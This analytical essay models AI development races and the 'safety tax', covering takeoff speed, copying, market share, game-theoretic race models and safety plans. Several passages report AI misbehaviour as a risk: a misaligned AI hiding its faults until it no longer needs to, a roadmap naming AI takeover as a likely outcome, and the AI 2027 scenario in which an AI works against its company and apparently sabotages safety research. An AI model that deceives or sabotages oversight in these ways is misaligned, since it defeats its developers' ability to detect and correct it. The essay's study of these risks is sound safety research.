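z′ = tg − dz

The safety tax t widens the gap in proportion to the leader's growth rate g, and diffusion at rate d closes it. If the two start level, the gap after a time T is:

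z = (tg/d) × (1 − e^(−dT))

Let t be 10 percent and d be 2 a year. At that value of d, half of any gap would close in about four months if the tax disappeared. Epoch's record has passed between companies about that often, though a company can retake it through its own research as well as by copying.

Capability grows a thousandfold in both a slow and a fast takeoff. In the slow one, at g = 1 a year, this takes 6.9 years, and the careful developer ends 5 percent behind. In the fast one, at g = 10 a year, it takes about eight months, and the careful developer ends 31 percent behind. The handicap reduces its growth rate by the same proportion in both cases, but in the fast takeoff it has much less time to copy what the leader has learned.

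Suppose the careful developer starts with half the market, and the logarithm of its market odds falls at a rate of 5z a year. A developer that stayed 10 percent behind for a year would drop from 50 to 37 percent of the market. That is about as fast as the market in which OpenAI's share of business use fell from 50 to 25 percent in about a year and a half. In the slow takeoff, the careful developer ends with 17 percent of the market. In the fast one, it ends with 31 percent, which by coincidence is also its capability deficit.

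So a careful developer can fall further behind in capability in a faster takeoff and still keep more of its customers. How many it loses depends on the size of the gap and how long it lasts. Customers have almost seven years to respond to a gap of about 5 percent in the slow takeoff, but only eight months to respond to a gap that averages about 20 percent in the fast one.

Kokotajlo and Davidson's disagreement about copying is a disagreement about d. The table shows what happens if diffusion or the market also changes speed.

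| Takeoff | Diffusion rate per year | Market speed | Capability deficit at the end | Final market share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2 | Normal | 5% | 17% |
| Fast | None | Normal | 50% | 23% |
| Fast | 2 | Normal | 31% | 31% |
| Fast | 6 | Normal | 15% | 39% |
| Fast | 20 | Normal | 5% | 46% |
| Fast | 2 | Ten times faster | 31% | Under 0.1% |
| Fast | 20 | Ten times faster | 5% | 17% |

If diffusion speeds up as much as AI progress does, the careful developer ends the fast takeoff only 5 percent behind and keeps 46 percent of the market. If customers also react ten times faster, the result is the same as in the slow takeoff, because everything has sped up equally. If customers speed up but diffusion doesn't, the careful developer loses nearly everything. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves relative to copying and purchasing.

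The slow takeoff limits the capability gap only if copying is quick. If copying took five years to close half of a gap, as in Sytsma's example, the careful developer would end 36 percent behind in the slow takeoff and 48 percent behind in the fast one. Market share similarly depends on how quickly customers move. If AI customers moved as slowly as in the estimate for French manufacturers, the careful developer would lose less than one percentage point of the market in either takeoff.

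Secrecy and openness therefore affect careful developers as much as speed does. Bostrom has warned in a paper on openness in AI development that sharing source code and scientific results could tighten competition. Sharing would help a careful developer stay close to a careless leader, but it would also help careless rivals stay close to a careful leader that might want to use some of its lead to work on safety.

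The illustration assumes steady growth and lets neither capability nor revenue feed back into research. With Davidson's accelerating growth, the capability results are very different. While the gap is small, it widens at a rate of roughly (t + z)g, because the leader grows faster both by avoiding the tax and by being ahead. Diffusion can limit the gap only while d is greater than g. At d = 2, it can no longer do so once the leader's capability doubles in less than about four months.

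Under Davidson's formula, something growing at a rate of g a year reaches infinity in 1/g years. Growth would therefore outpace diffusion at a rate of 2 a year about six months before the end, however long the takeoff had lasted. With thousandfold growth over the whole takeoff, the leader would grow fiftyfold in those six months if the takeoff lasted ten years, and five-hundredfold if it lasted one.

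When the equations are solved numerically with the same 10 percent tax, the careful developer ends the ten-year takeoff with roughly 18 percent of the leader's capability and the one-year takeoff with 3 percent. With steady growth, the figures were 95 and 69 percent. A long takeoff still helps, but much less if most of the growth comes at the end. Customers would have little time to respond as the gap widens in the final six months, since about half of all annual contracts would not come up for renewal in that period.

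## Race models in which the length of the race decides whether safety survives

In the calculations so far, a careful developer accepts its safety tax whatever its rival does. In race models, each developer chooses whether to take precautions, weighing the speed it would gain by skipping them against the risk of a disaster and considering what its rival is likely to do. In one model, developers skip precautions in short races but take them in long ones.

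### A race of W steps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models pairs of developers racing to complete the W development steps needed to dominate a field of AI. The first to finish wins a prize B, or they split it if they finish together. Each turn, they also share an income b from the products they have already made, in proportion to their speeds.

In each turn, a developer either plays safe, which costs c and advances it one step, or plays unsafe, which costs nothing and advances it s steps, where s is greater than 1. If it plays unsafe, others find out with probability p_fo, and it then earns no income that turn. A developer that skips safety throughout also has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. This probability halves if it skips safety only half the time.

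The developers follow one of three strategies. Some always play safe and some always play unsafe. Others are conditionally safe, meaning they play safe in the first turn and then copy their rival's previous move.

In the main example, the prize is 10,000, the income is 4 per turn, safety costs 1, unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast, and the risk of disaster is 0.6. If the race has 100 steps, the prize is worth 100 per step, far more than the income, and unsafe play dominates. If the race has a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step, and the safe and conditionally safe strategies dominate.

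### Why unsafe play spreads in short races

In a short race, the prize matters so much more than the income that we can ignore the income. The table gives a developer's average winnings per turn in the 100-step race, after allowing for the risk of disaster.

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Two safe developers finish together after 100 turns and get 5,000 each, or 50 per turn. An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize in about 67 turns, or 150 per turn, but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it, so it averages 60 per turn. Two unsafe developers split the prize and average 30 per turn each. Each developer does better by playing unsafe whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if they both played safe.

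Two thresholds show how this depends on the risk. Two safe developers each earn B/2W per turn, and two unsafe ones each earn (1 − p_r)sB/2W. Safety is therefore better for the pair if:

p_r > 1 − 1/s

For s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33. To find which strategy tends to spread, Han and colleagues compare their earnings against a rival that is equally likely to play either one. Safe play earns B/2W against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Unsafe play earns (1 − p_r)sB/W and (1 − p_r)sB/2W respectively. Adding up each strategy's earnings shows that safe play has the advantage if:

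p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.78. When the risk is between 0.33 and 0.78, both developers would earn more if both were safe, but unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone. Below 0.33, unsafe play is better for the developers as a group and also spreads. Above 0.78, the same is true of safe play.

"Better" here refers only to the developers' own earnings. If a disaster also harmed the public, safety could be better for society at a risk well below 0.33.

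The kind of dilemma also depends on where the risk falls within the zone. At a risk of 0.7, an unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would earn by playing safe, so it would stay safe if it were sure its rival would too. This holds whenever the risk is above 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67. Between 0.67 and 0.78, each developer therefore needs only credible assurance that its rival will play safe, but below 0.67 developers need something that changes the payoffs.

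A speed advantage of 1.5 corresponds to a safety tax of a third, far above the 3 to 10 percent considered earlier. But a smaller tax hardly helps. The dilemma zone runs from 0.10 to 0.70 with a 10 percent tax, and from 0.03 to 0.68 with a 3 percent tax. The upper threshold never falls below two-thirds because, in this model, the faster developer always wins and takes everything, however small its advantage. If luck or better researchers could outweigh a 3 percent difference in speed, the temptation to skip safety would be much weaker.

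The result also depends on what happens after a disaster. In the model, a safe developer gets none of the prize even if its unsafe rival's project collapses. That makes sense if the disaster ruins the prize for everyone, but not if it only sets back one company. Suppose the surviving developer can finish the race and collect the prize, and that disasters strike independently. A safe developer would then average 60 against an unsafe rival, while two unsafe developers would average 48 each. Playing safe would be the better reply to an unsafe rival, so unsafe developers could no longer drive out safe ones.

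Adding competitors makes matters worse. With five developers in each race, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because it is more likely that at least one of them plays unsafe and wins.

### Why safety can survive in long races

In a million-step race, the prize adds almost nothing to each turn's earnings, so the income decides the outcome. With a one in ten chance of detection per turn, the earnings are:

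| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Developer plays unsafe | 0.86 | 0.79 |

Safe play is now better against either kind of rival. An unsafe developer still takes a larger share of the income and avoids the cost of safety, but these advantages don't make up for a 60 percent chance of losing everything. A safe developer with an unsafe rival also keeps a reasonable income, whereas in the short race it gets almost nothing.

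Conditional safety helps only in long races. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one falls behind in the first turn and then matches its rival's speed. It loses only a tiny part of its income this way in a long race, but in a short race it finishes just behind and loses the prize. If nobody ever detects unsafe work, conditional safety has the advantage over unsafe play in long races at any risk above 0.25, while unconditional safety has it only at a risk above 0.64.

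The threshold of 0.25 is probably too favourable. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival skips safety in nearly every turn, but the formula for its earnings leaves out the risk of disaster. In a variant where one developer's disaster also wipes out its rival's earnings, the threshold rises to 0.5.

Han and colleagues also found a reversed dilemma in long races. When the risk is fairly low, developers may keep playing safe even though they would earn more if they all took risks. The researchers conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases. That advice would be sound only if disasters did little harm to anyone outside the race.

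### What makes a race short

A step in this model could take a day or a year, so W does not measure calendar time. The outcome depends on how the prize compares with the total income developers earn during the race. In the main example, where the chance of detection is one in ten, conditional safety gains the advantage over unsafe play at about 2,900 steps. Total income over a race of that length is about 11,600, so the prize is worth roughly 0.87 times the income. Unconditional safety gains the same advantage at about 22,000 steps, when the prize is worth only about 0.11 times the income.

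If the industry earns a steady income, we can convert these ratios into years. Conditional safety has the advantage in a ten-year transition if the prize is worth less than about nine years of the industry's income, and in a one-year transition if the prize is worth less than about ten months of that income. The length of the transition therefore decides the outcome only for prizes between those two values. Conditional safety lacks the advantage even in a ten-year transition if the winner gains lasting dominance over the world economy, and has it even in a one-year transition if finishing first brings only a few months of extra sales.

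Han and colleagues assume that the total risk of disaster from skipping safety is the same whether a race lasts 100 steps or a million. If each unsafe step carried its own risk, the total would be higher in the longer race, which would widen the contrast between the two races.

The reported frequencies of unsafe play also come from an indefinitely long run of races, which can't occur in a single historical transition. The simulation has a population of 100 developers, who race in pairs and imitate those who earn more. In the main example, a developer that compares itself with one earning 20 more per turn has an 88 percent chance of adopting the other's strategy. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random. The reported frequency is the share of time that the population spends playing unsafe over the whole run.

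The real transition to very capable AI will happen once, among a handful of developers with no earlier winner to copy. So if 90 percent of play in the simulation is unsafe, that doesn't mean developers have a 90 percent chance of skipping safety. The payoffs are more informative, because managers can work them out in advance. When the risk is 0.6 and the race is short, a manager who accepts these payoffs will cut safety without having seen anyone profit from it. When the risk is 0.7, the decision depends on what the manager expects the rival to do.

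However, people may not respond to risk as the thresholds predict. With a speed advantage of 1.5, the short-race model predicts that players will act safely at a 90 percent risk and unsafely at 60 percent, but Fernández Domingos and Han found no such difference in their experiment. The experiment's payoffs and uncertain finishing time may have moved the thresholds, but its results give little support to a sharp change in behavior at a 78 percent risk.

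### Penalties, rewards and unequal developers

In a short race, a higher chance of detection barely discourages unsafe play, because a developer that is caught loses some income but keeps its place in the race. Even losing its income for many later turns makes no difference. An effective penalty has to delay the developer or reduce its chance of winning the prize.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore adds punishers, safe developers that slow down unsafe rivals but also slow themselves down in the process. They might report a rival's misconduct to the authorities, for example, or refuse to work with it. If a punisher slows both itself and an unsafe rival by 1.125 steps per turn, the punisher stops altogether and the rival continues at a quarter of its former speed. In a 100-step race, this lowers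 the upper threshold from 0.78 to about 0.56, so punishers would have the advantage over unsafe developers at the 0.6 risk in the main example.

Punishers can still be replaced indirectly. Safe developers who don't punish do just as well, and once they are common, unsafe play can spread again. Punishment that does a lot of harm to its target at little loss to the punisher can also suppress risk-taking where the risk is low enough for developers to benefit from it.

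Rewards avoid that problem. In the same model, some safe developers speed up other safe developers by sharing knowledge or staff. This improves on ordinary safe play only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If the recipient gains 1 step per turn and the giver loses 0.5, the upper threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.67. Few developers keep giving rewards, because those that accept rewards without giving any do better. But even a few givers can help safe play spread. Within the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduces unsafe play more than rewards do.

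*Evolutionary game theory* (Han, 2023), an overview of this research, describes a further possibility, in which developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement. Sanctions apply only to those that sign and break their promise. In the simulations, this produced good outcomes without over-regulation. It relies on someone detecting and punishing a breach before the race ends, which is harder in a fast transition.

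All these models treat developers as equally well connected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead placed them on networks, where each competes with and imitates its neighbours. Arranging them on a grid, with four neighbours each, changed very little. Unsafe play became much less common on networks where a few developers have many links and most have few. The dilemma zone for short races shrank but did not disappear.

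In short races, the best-connected developers, or hubs, tended to play safe, and their neighbours copied them. Making the hubs permanently safe reduced unsafe play further. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe, 0.1 percent of the population, was usually enough to make everyone safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

This effect depends on hubs adding up their earnings from many separate races, which makes them rich and worth imitating. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, the results were almost the same as without a network. Frontier AI also probably lacks such hubs, because the few leading developers all compete with each other, which is closer to the original model. However, a large company that sells to many separate markets might act as a hub.

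### When a slight lead ends the race

In these models, a developer that is behind keeps racing, but economists who study patent races have asked when a firm in that position would drop out. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that, under some conditions, an arbitrarily small head start is enough to make a rival leave the race.

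In the simplest case, a firm's chance of making the discovery on any given day grows with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to repay one firm's costs, but not those of two firms that both stay until the end. Research loses money at first, but the firm that started earlier will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile even against a rival, and after that it will never quit. The later firm can foresee this from the start, so it leaves at once, even if its chance of winning would have been almost as good.

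A careful developer that starts slightly behind could therefore drop out before losing any customers. But if it starts slightly ahead, its rival drops out and the careful developer can take its time. The result requires that only one firm can survive and that the follower can never overtake the leader. Neither condition fits frontier AI well at present, since investors are funding several developers and different developers keep setting the record on Epoch's index.

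Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways for a follower to overtake the leader. If research has several stages, a firm that is behind may get lucky, finish the current stage first and become the favourite. Or it may speed up before the leader notices. In their model of the second case, firms move one or two steps per period and learn only afterwards what their rival did. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits. A firm one step behind may quit or sprint, and firms that are level usually sprint. If firms learn about each other's progress twice as quickly, a lead half as large is enough to make the follower quit.

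If developers learn about each other's progress every two months, a rival can make much more hidden progress between reports in a fast takeoff than in a slow one, so a developer that is slightly behind would have more reason to stay in the race. When developers publish their training results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, they reduce uncertainty about their progress and could make a small lead more discouraging to the developer behind.

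*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) studies a race in which progress is certain and each firm can respond to the other's moves. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Who wins depends on how much each firm values the prize, how patient it is, how efficiently it makes progress and how far it has to go. A careful developer with cheaper chips, for example, could therefore be the favourite despite its safety tax. Vickers's thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985), calls the absence of uncertainty the least satisfactory feature of this work.

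Adding uncertainty keeps the race going for longer. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) finds that the leader then works harder than the follower, and that effort increases as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) reports a similar result for a two-stage race, in which both firms speed up if the follower draws level. In that paper's simulations, a firm that fell behind never increased its effort, and it was most likely to quit if its fixed costs were high or the prize was small. A prize as large as lasting dominance would therefore give a trailing AI developer a strong reason to stay in the race.

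None of these patent models includes safety. If developers speed up partly by cutting tests, the pressure to cut them would be greatest when the leaders are close together.

### Spending a lead on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams.

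If everyone knows each team's capability, the leader can use its lead to be safer. Suppose it is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level S. The second team could catch up only by cutting its own safety to S − Δ, which would then be its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is S(1 − e). The two options are equal when S = Δ/e, so that is the highest level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. With half as much enmity, the same lead allows a level of 0.6.

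The table gives the probability of disaster when enmity is 1 and μ is 2, so that capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is less dangerous when teams differ more in capability, because skipping precautions is then less likely to change who wins. Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut safety. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. The model leaves out such agreements, which were the purpose of OpenAI's disclosures.

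The race in this model has no length, because the teams choose their safety levels once. However, the researchers suggest that teams in a real race might reach the same result gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others. A very short race could then end before safety had fallen all the way, the opposite of what Han and colleagues found. This depends on managers reacting only to cuts they have seen, since managers who anticipate cuts could make the full cut on the first day.

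A small lead may also be worse for safety than no lead. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model, developed with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, in which developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety is highest when one developer is far ahead, lower when developers are evenly matched, and can be lowest when one is slightly ahead, because the others may give up safety to catch up. In the simplest patent race, by contrast, a follower cannot catch up, so it drops out.

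This makes it risky to give a careful developer modest help. If a government subsidises the developer's computing power, a rival that is only moderately less concerned about safety may take more risks to keep up, and the overall danger can rise. The subsidy is more likely to help if the rival sees almost no danger. A discount for any developer that passes a safety audit looks more promising, because it would reward safety directly instead of changing who is ahead.

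## Which safety costs matter at which speed

The race models treat every precaution as lost speed. In practice, a precaution might instead make a model more expensive to run, or worse at some tasks. These handicaps can make a developer lose different kinds of competition, so a precaution that would ruin a developer in a fast takeoff may be survivable in a slow one, or the other way round.

### Delay, expense and worse performance

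In 2020 Kokotajlo proposed judging AI systems by three kinds of competitiveness. A system is date-competitive if its makers can finish it about as soon as rival systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and operate, and performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks as well. In 2022 Leike independently proposed three alignment taxes, which match Kokotajlo's categories except on the cost of running a model.

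| What the careful developer gives up | Kokotajlo's category | Leike's category |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | Date | Time to deployment |
| Money, staff and computing power to build a safe model | Cost | Development |
| Money and computing power to run it safely | Cost | Performance |
| Ability at some tasks | Performance | Performance |

Leike groups running costs with performance because a developer can often trade one for the other. If a safer model gives worse answers, the developer can have it answer each question several times and choose the best attempt. Answering every question twice doubles the computing bill, which Leike counts as a 100 percent tax. He gives a tax of 40 percent for a model that needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, but by the same method it should be 30 percent, because the first attempt isn't an extra cost.

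In a comment on Kokotajlo's essay, Christiano preferred to combine cost and performance into a single overhead percentage. Kokotajlo replied that the value of performance relative to cost depends on the competition. Doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter in an ordinary economy, but to a hundredth in a struggle for world power.

The effect of a safety cost also depends on whether it recurs. Leike's rough guess is that InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3. Most of that cost doesn't depend on the size of the model, so it becomes relatively smaller as models grow. Developers pay a running cost every time the model answers. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought developers could sustain a large development cost more easily than a running cost, such as that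 of a safety method that needs human feedback long after the model's release. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expected running costs to matter much less than development costs in deciding who controls the future. That is plausible if one early system determines the outcome, but less plausible if developers spend a decade competing for customers.

Developers can sometimes spend money to save time. OpenAI took about nine months to collect the data and train GPT-3 to be an assistant. By the time Leike wrote, it could do the same for a new model in about three months by reusing data and code. He warned that this saving won't last, since developers will need new methods once models do work that people struggle to evaluate. They may therefore have to build a new process just when progress is fastest.

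### Which cost loses in which future

Kokotajlo applied his categories to three imagined futures. The first is FOOM, a sudden takeoff inside one project, in which a system that arrives 100 days late loses even if it is twice as capable and half the price. For example, if the leader's capability grows steadily by a factor of a thousand in a year, it grows 6.6-fold in 100 days, so a rival that arrives then with twice the leader's original capability is still far behind. If the same growth takes ten years, the leader improves by only 21 percent in 100 days, and the better system wins easily.

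Expense matters much less in this future. Kokotajlo expected the first project able to start such a takeoff to attract huge investment, perhaps by becoming a government project, and to use the money to pay for alignment. The project's system also doesn't need to be the best, only good enough to start the takeoff. He later added that even here the earliest design might not win, because if there were only a few major projects and all were responsible, they might wait for a safer design.

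In Leike's gradual economic takeover scenario, the world economy accelerates over several decades and billions of AI agents come to dominate it, but nobody holds most of the power. The most popular designs shape the future, and they are popular because they are cheap and good. A developer can arrive late and still succeed, but one whose safeguards make every answer more expensive or worse loses customers year after year. Leike gives a small example from image generators. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses, and more people adopted Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which had fewer safeguards. He notes that the products also differed in other ways.

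The third future is a final conflict that lasts almost a decade. Several factions fight for control through propaganda, alliances and other means short of open war, and the cleverest strategist wins. A faction can win with expensive AI advisers but not with mediocre ones. Kokotajlo's example of a safety method that fails here is impact regularization, which means designing an AI to avoid large effects on the world. He thought such an AI could do well commercially but would be little use to a world leader who wanted large effects.

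The gradual takeover and the final conflict are both slow, but a 10 percent running cost might ruin a developer in one and hardly matter in the other. Which safety costs are dangerous therefore depends on whether the rivals are competing for customers or for power, as well as on how long the transition lasts.

### A three-month delay and a 10 percent running cost

Suppose again that two developers start equally capable and that the leader's capability grows a thousandfold at a steady rate. The careful developer either pauses once for three months to fix a problem or adds a safeguard that makes its service 10 percent more expensive to run but doesn't slow its research.

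For the delay, the table shows the careful developer's final capability as a percentage of its rival's. With copying, the developer keeps learning from its rival during the pause, and half of any gap closes in about four months, as in the earlier illustration. For the running cost, the table shows the careful developer's final share of the two developers' combined business, assuming the higher cost reduces its relative growth by 10 percent at each annual contract renewal.

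| Precaution | One-year transition | Ten-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay, no copying | 18% of rival's capability | 84% |
| Three-month delay at the start, with copying | 74% | Almost 100% |
| Three-month delay at the end, with copying | 26% | 87% |
| 10% running cost | 47% of the business | 26% |

In the one-year transition, the delay can eliminate most of the developer's relative capability, while the running cost drives away few of its customers. In the ten-year transition, an early delay does no lasting harm, but the running cost reduces the developer's original share by almost half.

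The ten-year figures for the delay assume that it happens only once. Suppose the rival produces a new generation of models every year for ten years, and the careful developer tests each generation for three months before starting the next. The careful developer then needs 15 months per generation, so it completes eight while its rival completes ten. If nobody copies, it ends with a quarter of its rival's capability. It can avoid most of this loss by testing one generation while it trains the next, but only if it will build on a model it hasn't finished testing.

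How much a safeguard's running cost harms a developer depends on the developer's profit margin. If a developer charges 100 for a service that costs 50 to run, a safeguard that raises running costs by 10 percent reduces its margin from 50 to 45. If a price war has pushed the price down to 60, the same increase halves the margin, from 10 to 5. A long transition gives competitors more time to push prices down, so the safeguard can become harder to afford even if its cost never changes.

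Developers can't always keep these costs separate. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models safety spending as coming out of the performance budget. Kokotajlo pointed out in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that a safety measure that uses computing power may also lengthen a training run. A developer that expects a fast takeoff should therefore try to spend money to avoid delay, for example by paying for more testers and running tests in parallel. In a slow takeoff, it may do better to spend a few extra months finding a safeguard that is cheaper to run.

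### Whether a middling speed is best

Kokotajlo hoped for an intermediate takeoff speed because alignment and competition both take time. An intermediate speed can work only if the developers working on alignment finish before competitors drive them out.

In the 2026 interview, Kokotajlo said that alignment would probably take more than a year. Developers can't rely on fixing faults as they appear, because a capable misaligned AI might hide its faults until it no longer needs to. He also expected developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design. He thought human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade, but found it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could finish in a few years.

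Suppose the alignment work takes three years. By the odds rule, a careful group that loses 10 percent of its relative growth every quarter takes about five years to fall from half the market to a tenth. A transition of three to five years would then be long enough to finish the work and short enough to end before the group falls that far. If the group loses 30 percent a quarter, it falls to a tenth in a year and a half, before the work is done, so no speed is suitable. If it loses 10 percent a year, the fall takes 21 years and the range of suitable speeds is very wide. These figures leave out adaptation, which could end the safety work much earlier.

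A transition that is long enough overall could still move too fast near the end. Kokotajlo's figure of a few years depends on having AI researchers that are both capable and trustworthy, and those may not exist until late in the transition. In Gan's model, the second half of the capability gain takes only three of the 18 months. Most of the transition would then pass before developers' AI could help much, leaving them very little time to use it.

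In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, governments choose where to slow down. The United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, pausing in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts. According to Rodriguez and Cox, companies would have to publish their research, which would let other companies and countries catch up. Many firms would then sell equivalent products for years. This is close to the intense competition on cost and performance that worried Kokotajlo in 2020, so the plan relies on regulation to keep firms from gaining by dropping safeguards. The devices for checking compliance would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, and every participant would have to pay for them. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like this plan happening at only 5 to 20 percent.

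### How the safety tax changes with capability

The examples so far keep the safety tax constant, but a more capable system may need much more safety work than a weak one, or much less. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, describes the tax as a function of capability. For each capability level C, there is a level of safety investment S that keeps the risk acceptable. If both are in the same units, such as dollars or researcher-months, the required tax is:

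safety tax at C = S(C) / C

Some problems need solving only once. After engineers invented error-correcting codes, they could keep using them to repair noisy signals with a small loss of efficiency. Other problems, such as computer security, continue because each change to the underlying systems creates new ways to attack them. Cotton-Barratt expects most dangerous technologies to involve both kinds of problem. A weak technology needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because the research is finished. The required safety tax therefore usually peaks in between.

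He thinks the height of that peak matters most to whether developers can coordinate to bear the tax, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts and how high the tax remains in the long run. He includes the long-run level because competition will eventually have time to act on it. A long enough peak can also give competition that time.

Suppose the peak takes up a quarter of the transition. During the peak, safety work shrinks a careful developer relative to its competitors by 30 percent per quarter, and at other times it has no effect. In a one-year transition, the peak lasts three months, and a developer that started with half the market ends with 41 percent. In a ten-year transition, the peak lasts two and a half years, and the developer ends with less than 3 percent. A constant loss of 3 percent per quarter would have left it with 23 percent over the same ten years. A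 large temporary loss can therefore do more damage than a small permanent one if slow progress keeps developers at the peak long enough.

But a short peak may not leave enough time for the work. Cotton-Barratt notes that developers may be able to start some safety research only after reaching a certain capability level, and may need time to think it through. If this research takes six months and the peak would otherwise last three, a careful developer has to stop for another three months or continue without the results. A fast takeoff can therefore turn an expense into a delay, which is the most harmful kind of safety cost at that speed.

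In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax for AI to peak at mild to moderate superintelligence. An AI about as capable as a human would find it hard to build an independent power base or run a secret research lab, especially if companies were watching for this. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, somewhat weaker systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to align it. He is not very confident in this picture.

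The height of the peak depends on whether AI automates capability research or safety research first. Suppose developers need one unit of safety research for every ten units of capability research, and AI makes capability research five times as productive but safety research only twice as productive. A developer then has to raise its safety spending from 10 to 25 percent of its capability spending to keep the same ratio of research. If the two multipliers were swapped, 4 percent would be enough. Cotton-Barratt thinks developers may automate capability research first, because they can measure capability more easily than safety. Epoch found that progress has sped up most clearly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, which gives this concern some support.

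Cotton-Barratt expects the imbalance to disappear as AI gets better at questions that nobody can settle with a simple test. Will Aldred was less optimistic in a comment on the essay. He gave only a 30 to 40 percent chance that a superintelligence trying to do what its developers wanted would, by default, be good enough at philosophy to avoid causing a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about factual questions that experiments can't yet settle. Developers could train this skill on simplified problems whose answers they already know. If they can't, the peak could last much longer than he expects.

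Leike argues that automated safety research might be affordable even if it is very inefficient, because AI systems that do this research inside a company don't have to win customers. If the research for a new model would ordinarily cost 1 percent of the model's development budget, a tax of 1,000 percent raises its cost to only 11 percent. A developer could therefore use a slow, expensive AI that it trusts instead of a better one that it doesn't. The safety research would still have to finish on time, because if it falls behind capability research, the developer can only slow down or pause.

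### A lead as a budget of months

A developer whose nearest rival needs six months to reach its present position can stop for almost six months and still be first. If safety work instead slows the developer's research by 10 percent throughout the transition, and the rival doesn't slow down, the lead shrinks by about a tenth of a month each month. A six-month lead would then last five years. In a one-year transition, the developer would lose only 1.2 months of its lead, but in a ten-year transition it would lose first place halfway through.

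*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough plan for how a responsible company might spend a lead of 1 to 12 months. The company keeps improving its AI until the AI can take over both AI research and safety research. The company then pauses and spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy. When it hands over the work, it keeps part of the lead in reserve so that the AI doesn't have to rush.

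The main reason to pause so late is that more capable AI speeds up safety research more, so a pause of the same length produces more of it. *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* similarly advises a careful developer to improve its models aggressively until AI speeds up AI research more than threefold, while spending most of its safety resources on preparation. But a developer following this advice looks much like a careless one until the pause, and its managers may then decide not to stop.

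The roadmap allows for earlier pauses in some circumstances. A company with an unusually large lead can pause more than once. If Chinese developers progress mainly by using leaked American methods, an early slowdown loses almost none of the lead, because it slows the followers too. Even so, the roadmap describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome of the whole plan, because a lead of this size provides too little safety.

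The value of each month of lead in a fast takeoff depends on how much of the safety work AI can do. Suppose the work requires two months of human reading, argument and decisions, plus research that would take people 60 months. If AI speeds up the research by a factor of m, the total time in months is:

time needed = 2 + 60/m

The work takes 22 months at a threefold speed-up, eight at tenfold, and just over three at fiftyfold. A developer with a six-month lead can finish all of it within that lead once AI speeds up the research fifteenfold. A developer with a two-month lead can never finish in time, however good its AI becomes, because the human part alone uses up the lead.

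*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a company in about this position. By September 2027, its AI makes a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week, and its Chinese rival is two months behind. The safety team finds signs that the AI is working against the company and asks to stop using it, but the evidence is inconclusive and a pause could lose the company its lead. In one of the two endings, the oversight committee votes six to four to continue. At this speed, the company could make more than eight years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress in two months. But it can't simply use that speed for safety research, because it suspects the AI of sabotaging that research.

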